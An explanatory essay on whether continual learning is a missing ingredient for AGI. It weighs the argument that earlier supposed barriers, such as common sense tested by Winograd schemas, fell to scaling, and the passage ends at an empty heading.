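# Continual Learning and the Argument from AI Barriers That Fell to Scaling

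## The continual learning objection and the background to it

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. People do it in every job, and an employee is usually much more useful in her second year than in her first week. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not learn this way. A developer trains and releases a model, which then serves every user without changing. Since mid-2025, several prominent researchers and commentators have argued that this gap is a barrier to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the knowledge work people do. Others expect larger models and fairly small changes in method to close the gap, as they closed earlier gaps in AI.

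### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's output is useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer published by Transformer, treats learning as a change in these weights.

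Most of the training is pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, largely from the internet. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights after each batch of text to reduce its errors. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that pretraining has two separate effects. The network picks up knowledge, and it forms internal procedures for spotting and continuing patterns, which later let it handle a new task from a few examples.

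For some years, scaling was the surest way to build a better model. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the recipe to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). A developer increases the computing power, the data and the size of the network together, and can count on an improvement. Companies liked scaling because it was a lower-risk investment than paying researchers to come up with ideas.

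After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. In Karpathy's example, a model attempts a mathematics problem hundreds of times, and a checker compares its answers with the right one. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a single verdict at the end of a long attempt gives the model very little information to learn from.

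After training, the developer deploys the model with frozen weights, so telling a chatbot that it did well or badly does not change them. Some products appear to remember their users, but according to Transformer, they keep notes from past chats in a separate database and consult them when needed. Everything the model can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output, has to fit in its context window. By January 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, the larger of which holds about 25 novels. Within the window, a model can improve at a task from examples or corrections, which researchers call in-context learning. This does not change the weights, and the improvement does not carry over to a new session.

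Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of the context window to working memory. Patel offered him a calculation that illustrates the contrast, using Llama 3, a Meta model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) holds about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.07 bits per training token. In use, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures are for storage, much of which may be redundant, so they do not measure how much the model has learned. But they help explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better with the chapter in front of it than from its training.

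Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every user's comments. One partial exception is the code-completion model of the programming tool Cursor, which the reinforcement learning researcher Khurram Javed cites in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). Cursor's makers collect data from many users and update the weights in one batch. Javed notes that this doesn't help someone who wants to teach her own copy something particular.

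### Patel's version of the objection

The best-known statement of the objection is Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), which he posted that June on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote it against the view that existing models would transform the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped. Patel thought large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get ordinary human labour out of the models, not because managers were timid. He had tried to do it himself, and estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for producing his podcast. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts the way a human editor would, and to pick out clips worth posting on Twitter. Sometimes he had one co-write an essay with him, passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at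 these tasks, even though short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output should suit a language model better than almost anything.

The lack of improvement troubled Patel more than the score itself. "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box," he wrote. A user can keep rewording the standing instructions, but in Patel's experience this produces nothing close to the improvement of a human employee. His editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what the audience responded to and what he liked, and by changing how they worked. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

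Patel grants that models improve within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but they can become good after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model his version. This improvement is lost when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works around the limit by compressing a long session into a summary. Patel expects such summaries to be brittle outside software, where less of the relevant experience exists as text. Even in software, he had seen the agent undo an optimisation they had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

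He also doubts that further training a released model by reinforcement learning would work. His editors would never have become good if someone had had to build a special practice environment for each part of their work. A smarter model might invent its own practice problems from a user's general comments, but he thinks this sounds very hard and does not know how well it would carry over to different tasks.

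This is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, immediately challenged it in a reply under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He wrote that simple further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for these particular podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. He added that on most useful tasks, models were limited by something other than an inability to learn on the job. Patel later conceded to Karpathy that perhaps he should have tried such training. But he also said that his friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get models to write good flashcard prompts by using examples in the context window, retrieval of stored material and further training on examples, and that none of these produced cards that satisfied him. The two anecdotes show that in 2025 a motivated and technically able user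 could not easily get a model to learn his preferences and keep them, though they do not settle whether more determined training would have worked.

Patel's forecast is less pessimistic than his essay's title suggests. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. He saw no obvious way to fit such learning into current models, but he thought seven years was a long time, about as long as OpenAI's GPT series had existed. He expected a broken early version of continual learning to appear well before a good one.

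### Who shares the worry

People often list Karpathy, Sutskever and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton on Patel's side. All three have said that language models are missing something important, but they disagree about what.

Karpathy's view is the closest to Patel's. He told Patel that models "don't have continual learning" and that they restart from scratch each time, with zero tokens in the context window. He suggested that people build up a context during the day and distil some of it into the brain during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent step. But he also listed other deficits, including too little intelligence and weak computer use, and his estimate of about a decade covers all of them. He based that figure on intuition from some 15 years in the field. He called the problems tractable and expected that AI in ten years would probably still be a giant neural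 network trained in much the same way as today.

Sutskever called Patel's emphasis on continual learning "an important and correct thing", but his own main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. The second will probably have the better career, and current models resemble the first. If he is right, the problem is how much a model learns from its training, and unfreezing the weights would not fix that by itself. Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

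Sutton takes the strongest position. Patel's introduction to *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, the September 2025 podcast episode with Sutton, summarized it as the claim that no amount of scaling will let language models learn on the job, so a new architecture is necessary. Sutton's own argument is broader. He holds that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so they have no standard for telling right actions from wrong ones and nothing to learn from during use. He also argues that agents need to learn on the job because the world is too big for anyone to teach them in advance about the particular clients and colleagues they will meet. In a proper continual learner, he says, this information "just goes into the weights". By 2026 he was making the point about frozen weights directly, telling Sequoia Capital that in a deployed language model "the weights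 never change". He thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He has a stake in the matter, having founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience.

So only Sutton rejects language models as a starting point. The others all argue, in some form, that current AI lacks an ability and will not gain it without a new idea (a "missing-ingredient claim"). But Karpathy's version is mild, and Sutskever's is mainly about generalization.

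### What the parties mean by AGI

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Karpathy uses the one he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. People often leave out physical work, which he considers a large concession because he guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is knowledge work someone could do from home. Patel also leaves out physical work, but requires AGI to do all knowledge work.

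Sutskever distrusts the term "AGI" because he thinks it arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that can do nothing else, and went too far. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He has in mind a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Sutton prefers to talk about intelligence, and follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

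These differences affect the argument because a system that cannot learn on the job fails by definition if the target is a mind that can learn any job. If the target is a system that can do the jobs, it is an open question whether enough prior training and a long enough context window could replace learning.

### The reply, and why forecasts depend on it

Optimists answer that common sense, learning from a few examples and multi-step reasoning were also once thought to be missing from AI, and that larger models and modest changes of method produced each of them. They conclude that continual learning will probably be solved the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that it too is "not as difficult as it seems".

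In the comments under Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, found that his one serious disagreement with Patel was over continual learning. They agreed about nearly everything else, including roughly when AI would manage the small-business taxes. Kokotajlo gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028, about four years earlier than Patel expected. He reasoned that once AI surpasses the best human programmers, research on algorithms will speed up, so an advance that seems due in 2032 will arrive within months. Greenblatt's median date for drastic change was close to Patel's, but he thought models differed from people in learning ability only by degree. In his view, they were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more data to learn from it, but both weaknesses were shrinking. He expected AI to fully automate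 AI research before it matched the best human learners.

The economic forecasts also differ. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on the podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on the tasks is easy enough to collect. Patel thought that a stall would put less than a quarter of white-collar employment at risk. He expected the value of AI to jump sharply once continual learning arrived, since copies of one model could work in many jobs and pool what they learned. But he saw a tension in forecasts of short timelines. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that if a human-like learner were really close, the laboratories' heavy investment in training on checkable outcomes would be "doomed".

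In his June essay, Patel wrote that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, a pace he thought chips, electricity and money could not sustain beyond 2030. If scaling and modest changes are enough to produce continual learning, it should appear while growth is fastest. If it needs a new idea, more computing power may help researchers find one, but it is hard to predict when from the growth rate. Patel himself expected the chance of AGI in any given year to fall steeply after 2030, so he could consistently think that AGI might well come within the decade and that, if it didn't, the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

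## The argument from past barriers, premise by premise

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel told Amodei he could believe that AI companies would solve continual learning within a few years. But hardly anyone had been talking about it a couple of years earlier, and Patel worried that once the companies solved it, people might notice something else that human workers can do and models can't. He asked why we shouldn't expect more such surprises.

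Amodei answered that continual learning "might not be a barrier at all", and pointed to a history of supposed "barriers that end up kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute". People had said that models could handle syntax but not semantics, that they only picked up statistical correlations, and that they could not reason. Then models became very good at code and mathematics. He conceded that some barriers are real, such as the need for data, and that continual learning might be another.

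Amodei was already making this argument in November 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he traced the objection about syntax and semantics to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and added another, that a model could write a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph. Every time, he said, researchers had found a way around the problem or scaling had provided one. He presented the argument as an extrapolation from this track record, saying that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would be like the last ten. His 2026 version is more modest, since he no longer says that every barrier fell.

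### The Big Blob of Compute

The phrase "big blob" comes from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document that Amodei dates to 2017 and had not published as of August 2023. When he wrote it, researchers were working on robotics, game-playing and reasoning as separate problems. He hypothesized that a few general factors matter far more than clever methods for particular problems, which matter very little.

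In 2026 he recalled seven of them. Four are the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the data's quality and breadth, and the length of training. A fifth is a training objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal. The other two, normalization and conditioning, keep the calculations numerically stable so that training makes good use of the computing power.

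Amodei gave Patel a slightly different list in August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. It included the size of the model and "symmetries", meaning how well a network's architecture suits its data. Convolutional networks, for example, build in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. LSTMs, which were common in language processing before transformers, suit sequences but cannot look back over all of a long text. Amodei considered this a structural weakness that limited what the computing power could achieve. He had forgotten the seventh factor, and said there could as easily have been five or nine. Patel suggested that, on this view, a new architecture only removes artificial hindrances and does not make the computing power any stronger. Amodei said that was roughly how he thought about it.

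The hypothesis is therefore much broader than the usual sense of scaling, which is using more computing power, data and parameters with the same method. A new training objective and the transformer both fit within it. It does rule out the idea that reasoning or common sense needs its own specially designed component. But almost any successful invention can be described afterwards as removing a hindrance, so a barrier may have "dissolved" in Amodei's sense even though someone first needed a new idea. This makes the record of past barriers a weaker reply to people who say continual learning needs a new idea. Amodei regards Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as basically the same hypothesis, but Sutton thinks language models are the wrong thing to scale.

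### Kokotajlo's version

Kokotajlo made a similar argument in a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some people expect AGI to take a long time because they think current methods lack something crucial, such as human data efficiency or the ability to go on learning after deployment. Kokotajlo replied that there was "a very terrible track record of people making claims in this reference class". He said that over the previous ten years or so, prestigious experts had claimed that deep learning could not do causal reasoning or had no common sense, and that AI systems showed these abilities a few years later. This track record was part of why he expected the remaining barriers to fall within a decade.

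He gave a 30 to 40 percent chance that the sceptics were right about something like this and that the current paradigm would stall over the next few years. Even then, he thought there was a strong chance that researchers would solve the problem in the following decade, perhaps in 2030, 2033 or 2035. His reasons were that the industry is extremely rich and that the past ten years had brought several changes of comparable size, including language models and AI agents. He wished sceptics would explain why, at that pace, the problems should last for decades. He assumed that researchers were publishing signs of progress on continual learning, but he knew of nothing major, and nothing good enough for the companies' main products.

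Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, brought rapid progress on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Some sceptics responded that these models were a new paradigm and that their doubts had only been about the old one. Kokotajlo called this moving the goalposts, but he was also willing to grant the point, because he had predicted the new paradigm and it had succeeded within a few years. This is reasonable for a forecaster, since the date matters more than the method. But a record that includes new paradigms is evidence that researchers solve such problems quickly, not that larger models solve them.

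### The argument in four steps

Neither man sets the argument out formally. Written as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Researchers have named many abilities that AI of the current kind supposedly lacked and could not gain without a new idea.
2. Most of these barriers gave way to scaling and modest tweaks.
3. Continual learning is like those barriers in the ways that matter.
4. So continual learning will probably give way too, and soon.

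Someone can accept any of the premises and reject the next, and different evidence bears on each.

### What the sceptics claimed

It is easy to agree that experts have doubted neural networks many times. But a fair count needs to know who said what, and when. Kokotajlo names no experts when he makes the argument, and Amodei names only Chomsky. The exact wording matters because "models can't reason" could mean any of the following:

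- Neural networks can never reason.
- Scaling alone will not produce a model that reasons.
- Present models do not reason.

If a neural network later reasons well, the claim that neural networks can never do so is false, however its developers built it. The claim that scaling alone won't produce good reasoning is false only if scaling was enough. If the developers also needed a new training method, the sceptic was right. The claim that present models can't reason well may have been true when someone made it, and a later model's success doesn't change that.

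The prominent sceptics about continual learning do not say neural networks can never do it. Karpathy expects AI to keep using giant neural networks, and Patel gives even odds of success by 2032. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but according to Sequoia Capital, he and Javed are trying to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning. The sceptics criticise present models and, in Sutton's case, scaling. So a long list of people who wrongly said "never" is weak evidence against them. Better evidence would be how often people who said scaling would not be enough turned out to be wrong.

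### What brought the barriers down

The term "modest tweak" in the second premise can cover very different remedies, from a reworded prompt to a new stage of training. The remedies fall in a rough order, based on how far they depart from training a larger model of the same kind.

| Remedy | Past example | Possible use for continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Larger models that learn more from their context window |
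| New data or training objective | Broad web text after GPT-1's fiction; reinforcement learning on mathematics | Training on longer contexts, or by reward across many sessions |
| More computation or written reasoning at the time of use | Models that write out their working before answering | Spending more computation on reviewing earlier work |
| Outside tools and memory | Models that write short programs to solve puzzles | Stored notes from earlier sessions |
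| New architecture or learning rule | Transformers in place of LSTMs | Weights that change during use without catastrophic forgetting |

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best-known case for scaling alone. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and that most people, Gwern included, were surprised that the returns did not diminish. As Amodei remembers it, the earlier step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 also depended on a change in training data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. The models began to generalize when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web.

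Amodei's account of reasoning in language models changed between 2023 and 2025. In September 2023 he told the venture capital firm a16z that according to conventional wisdom, language models "couldn't reason at all". He had been surprised that some of the simple Python programs GPT-3 wrote were not copies of anything online, and he concluded that further scaling would make models very good at reasoning. By the summer of 2025 he was saying that the apparent obstacle around reasoning "turned out just to be RL", together with letting the model write things down (interview transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025).

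Reinforcement learning changes the training objective, and writing things down uses extra computation when the model is run. So by Amodei's later account, someone who said in 2023 that scaling up next-token prediction would not produce strong reasoning has a fair claim to have been right. That claim is limited, though, because developers applied reinforcement learning to models that were already very large, and Amodei says its results also improve steadily with scale. Scores on mathematics contests, for instance, rise with the logarithm of training time. Amodei had also told Patel in August 2023 that he would turn to some kind of reinforcement learning if next-token prediction stopped working.

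Some barriers have not fallen. In 2023 Amodei estimated that a person hears hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, whereas models trained on hundreds of billions or trillions. In 2026 he still called this gap a "genuine puzzle", but guessed that it probably didn't matter. Models still learned far less efficiently than people, but they became useful because developers could give them more data. When Amodei talks about finding "a way around" a barrier, he may mean that a model gained the missing ability or that it managed without it. Either supports optimism, but only the first is a precedent for models acquiring continual learning. Amodei also told Patel in 2023 that good values were not guaranteed to emerge with scale, so even then he did not think that scaling supplies everything.

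The premise therefore depends on what happened with common sense, few-shot learning and multi-step reasoning. In each case, the evidence is the original claim, the later result, and the smallest change that was enough to produce that result.

### Whether continual learning resembles them

Amodei groups continual learning with past barriers mainly because models already have a weak form of it, learning within the context window. He places this somewhere between short-term and long-term human learning. He places pretraining between human learning and evolution, which gives people much of their mental equipment before birth. On this view, the stages of learning differ between models and people, and a model need not have an exact counterpart to every kind of human learning. In-context learning might then be an early sign of continual learning, as the small programs GPT-3 wrote were an early sign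 of better reasoning.

But Amodei's explanation of why scaling works fits the older barriers better. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language contains a few simple patterns and a long tail of rarer, more complex ones. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a noun and a verb. A somewhat larger one learns which nouns and verbs make sense together, and an even larger one learns to write a coherent paragraph. He called this pure speculation, but it would explain why scaling overcame the objections about semantics and paragraphs.

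All of those patterns were in the training text. A larger model still can't learn from that text what a new client wants or what a team decided last week, because the text doesn't contain it. Training can teach a model to pick up such information quickly from its context window, and larger models may well do this better. But to keep the information after the session ends, the model needs a context that lasts, a store of notes, or weights that change.

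Amodei's example of a real structural weakness was the LSTM, which could not make use of the distant past. A model with frozen weights is similarly cut off from anything that has left its context window and that nobody has stored elsewhere. The LSTM is an awkward precedent for the argument because the remedy was a new architecture. This does not show that continual learning needs one too, since a sufficiently long context might do instead. The third premise depends on how much a model with frozen weights can do, and on whether experiments show larger models retaining new material better and forgetting less.

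### Three different conclusions

People who use the argument may conclude that AI does not need continual learning, that scaling will produce it, or that ordinary research will soon solve it. Amodei has said something in favour of each conclusion, with varying confidence.

He is most confident that AI will have enormous effects even without continual learning. In the 2025 interview he imagined a Nobel-winning biologist who could no longer absorb new information. He argued that one such person would struggle, but ten million copies would still make many breakthroughs. In 2026 he said that existing methods were certainly enough to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, and pointed to coding agents as systems that already do well without learning on the job.

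He is more careful about whether AI needs continual learning to become "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a vast number of AI copies as capable as Nobel Prize winners. He said broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough", but that he didn't know for sure and there might be gaps.

His strongest statement on scaling is from 2025, when he said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning "will fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". Even then, he did not claim that scaling alone would be enough. The route he has explained most fully is a longer context window. He saw no reason in machine learning why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, though he said this would fill many of the gaps but not all of them.

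Patel objected in 2026 that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range. He also said users found that models got worse on very long text. Amodei replied that performance can drop when a developer trains a model on shorter contexts than it later serves. He called longer contexts an engineering problem, mainly one of training on them and fitting the stored material into the chips' memory.

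He also thinks that ordinary research may solve the problem soon. He told Patel that there was "a good chance" of this within a year or two, so by February 2028 at the latest. In 2025 he sketched one possible approach, in which an agent learns both within each episode of work (an inner loop) and across episodes (an outer loop). In the same interview he denied that Anthropic relied only on scale, saying that every new version of Claude involved improvements to the architecture, data and training methods.

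Patel asked Amodei when an AI that had worked with Patel for six months would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience. Amodei's hunch was that the odds were about even within one to three years, and he put the chance within ten years at 95 to 99 percent. Both estimates are for the result, regardless of how developers achieve it.

The three conclusions affect the sceptics differently. If AI can do without continual learning, it doesn't matter for AGI whether this barrier falls like the others. If researchers solve it with a new learning rule, people who said a new idea was necessary will have been right, though anyone who expected the search to take decades will have been wrong. Only the conclusion that scaling will produce continual learning flatly contradicts the missing-ingredient claim, and Amodei has not asserted that conclusion without qualification.

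The word "soon" also needs separate support. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that a model's average error in predicting text falls very predictably with scale, but that it is hard to predict when a specific ability will arrive. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day. Scaling trends therefore can't be used to predict when continual learning will arrive. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would watch for it directly. He said a new type of model that kept learning after release would probably be a very big deal, and that the longer such breakthroughs take to arrive, the stronger the evidence for longer timelines.

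## Common sense as a past barrier

Common sense is the best-known barrier on the optimists' list. In AI research, the term covers everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as knowing that a big object won't fit in a small box or that a lawyer shouldn't turn up to court in a bathing suit. For decades, many researchers thought machines could have this knowledge only if people wrote it down for them or built in some basic grasp of objects, space and causes. Large language models learned a great deal of it from text.

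### Why it seemed to need something new

John McCarthy thought a program that understood language would need three main parts. A parser would turn English into an artificial language suited to logic, and a second component would work out the facts of a particular story. A third would store general information about the world, from which the program could deduce what the story left unsaid. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the most ambitious attempt to supply this information, the Cyc project, whose staff spent decades entering everyday facts and rules by hand. Lenat hoped that once the program knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading.

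Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, argued instead that they lacked inborn ways of representing things like objects, space and causality. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), he sided with the nativists, who think human learning starts from these. Marcus treated OpenAI's GPT-2, which had none of them, as a test of the opposite view, that experience is essentially enough. He concluded that "so far it has failed", and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

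### A test meant to defeat word statistics

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of understanding that a computer could grade. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern illustrated it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

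The program has to work out what "it" refers to, which is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The reader knows that an object has to be smaller than its container, so either the object is too big or the container is too small, and the reader can tell which from the last word. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could stand for either noun in both versions. A rule such as "choose the nearer noun" gets only one version right. Since the examiner picks one version of each pair at random, any rule that ignores the changed word will score about 50 percent.

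The designers also tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from word statistics. They rejected a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since a program could solve it by counting which words occur near each other. In a pair they accepted, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". Those two words appear in very similar contexts, but swapping them changes who "she" refers to.

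Levesque and colleagues therefore called the test "Google-proof". They predicted that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much", as long as nobody had posted the answers online. In Winograd's own example, town councillors refuse a permit to angry demonstrators because they "feared" or "advocated" violence, and the choice of verb determines which group "they" refers to. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of those two words could change the answer. In their view, a program would need background knowledge that the sentence doesn't express, and they called using that knowledge thinking.

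Other researchers doubted from the start that passing the test would mean so much. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a February 2011 email to Davis in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he expected engineers to find "clever tricks" for this one narrow puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

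### From guessing to 90 percent

People score about 95 percent on Winograd schemas, and the table shows how quickly machines approached that score. The 2018 figure is from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the GPT-3 figure is from OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, and the others are from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six contest entries | 60 pronoun puzzles, mostly from literature | 58% |
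| 2018 | First system above chance on the original collection | 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Pretrained language model with further training | 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on similar puzzles | The same 273 | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no training on the task | The same 273 | 88% |

Knowledge entered by hand did poorly in the 2016 contest. Most contestants relied on it, but they had entered only what the published examples required, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones. According to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and there was no second round.

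The method that worked was close to the one the designers had tried to exclude. A model such as Facebook's RoBERTa is trained to fill in missing words in an enormous amount of text, so it can be used to predict which noun fits better in the pronoun's place. Nobody programmed in rules about trophies or councillors. Hovy also guessed right about the graduate student, since Vid Kocijan was one when he built the system that scored 72.5 percent.

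Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, declared it defeated together with Marcus and Kocijan. They thought Hofstadter had been right and the schemas were a poor test of common sense, so they did not conclude that the models had it.

Some of the schemas were flawed. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved with simple associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get it "repaired", a word that goes with roofs much more often than with trees. But these flaws explain little of the improvement, because a program that got all 37 right by association and guessed at the rest would score only about 57 percent.

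In a 2021 study quoted in the survey, Elazar and colleagues raised a more serious objection. They blamed the apparent progress on lax scoring, remaining flaws in the puzzles, and leakage of relevant knowledge and reasoning from the models' huge training sets. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. Leakage is a particular problem here because Davis had posted the schemas on the web, and OpenAI found some of them in GPT-3's training data. Kocijan and colleagues add that models often picked the right noun but not the right explanation for it.

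Researchers built harder tests in response. WinoGrande, from 2019, has about 44,000 puzzles written by paid online workers, and its makers used an algorithm to discard puzzles that could be solved through statistical quirks. Kocijan and colleagues say that its puzzles are often flawed too. Other tests require an explanation along with the answer. In Winoground, from 2022, a system must match two pictures to two captions that differ only in word order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding plants" and "plants surrounding a lightbulb". By 2021, about two years after WinoGrande's release, language models with further training had reached near-human scores on the text-only puzzles, including WinoGrande.

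### The quarrel over GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus preferred to test models with short, odd stories. In his January 2020 essay, he prompted GPT-2 with a description of four plates with one cookie on each, and it gave the total as 24. Another prompt began with a speaker who grew up in Mykonos, a Greek island, and GPT-2's completion described the speaker as fluent in Creole.

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. That August, Marcus and Davis published a new set of failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one story, a thirsty person absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, it suggested cutting a door in half to get a dining table into the living room. Marcus and Davis said GPT-3 learned correlations between words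 "and nothing more", and that more data would make its language more fluent but not make it trustworthy.

The article showed only failures, but the full results were mixed. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran 157 tests for them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis (2020) listed all the tests in a supplement, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, and warned there that the tests were unsystematic and that nobody should use them as a benchmark.

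The wording of the prompt also mattered. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes putting Marcus's old GPT-2 questions to GPT-3 as a conversation with a very smart physicist, Stephen Hawking, and getting good answers to all of them. Marcus and Davis had expected this defence, having themselves got the right answer about grape juice by offering GPT-3 a choice between a safe and a dangerous mixture. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had learned nothing about the world. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) found a similar weakness in fixed benchmarks, where the prompt format and scoring method could shift a large model's results by up to 19 percent.

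*My Bet*, a June 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave the optimists' argument its best-known form. It describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI, and someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it can't do and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander tried the old failures on the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the failures from an earlier GPT-3. That March, a post on a statistics blog, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), had raised the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting published failures by hand, so Alexander also tried his own variations on the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of this.

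Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 examples from their original set, including those GPT-3 had got right. The answers were less bizarre than before, but the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. In 2020, GPT-3 had correctly said that seven frogs remain when two of six leave and three join, but the newer version said five. Davis and Marcus rightly pointed out that Alexander had retried only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Since GPT-3's answers varied from one run to the next, some failures would have turned into successes without any improvement. But Davis and Marcus also marked strictly. They failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or a fork.

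Neither result isolates the effect of size. Alexander thought he was using a bigger model, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, conceded that some of the examples no longer made the models fail, but saw "zero qualitative change" because the models still had no internal model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he too expected them to find many. He had predicted only that later models would fix particular mistakes, and had said in his first post that this would not prove Marcus wrong, since a chatbot could overcome every flaw on a list and still be nothing like a human mind.

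### LeCun's table

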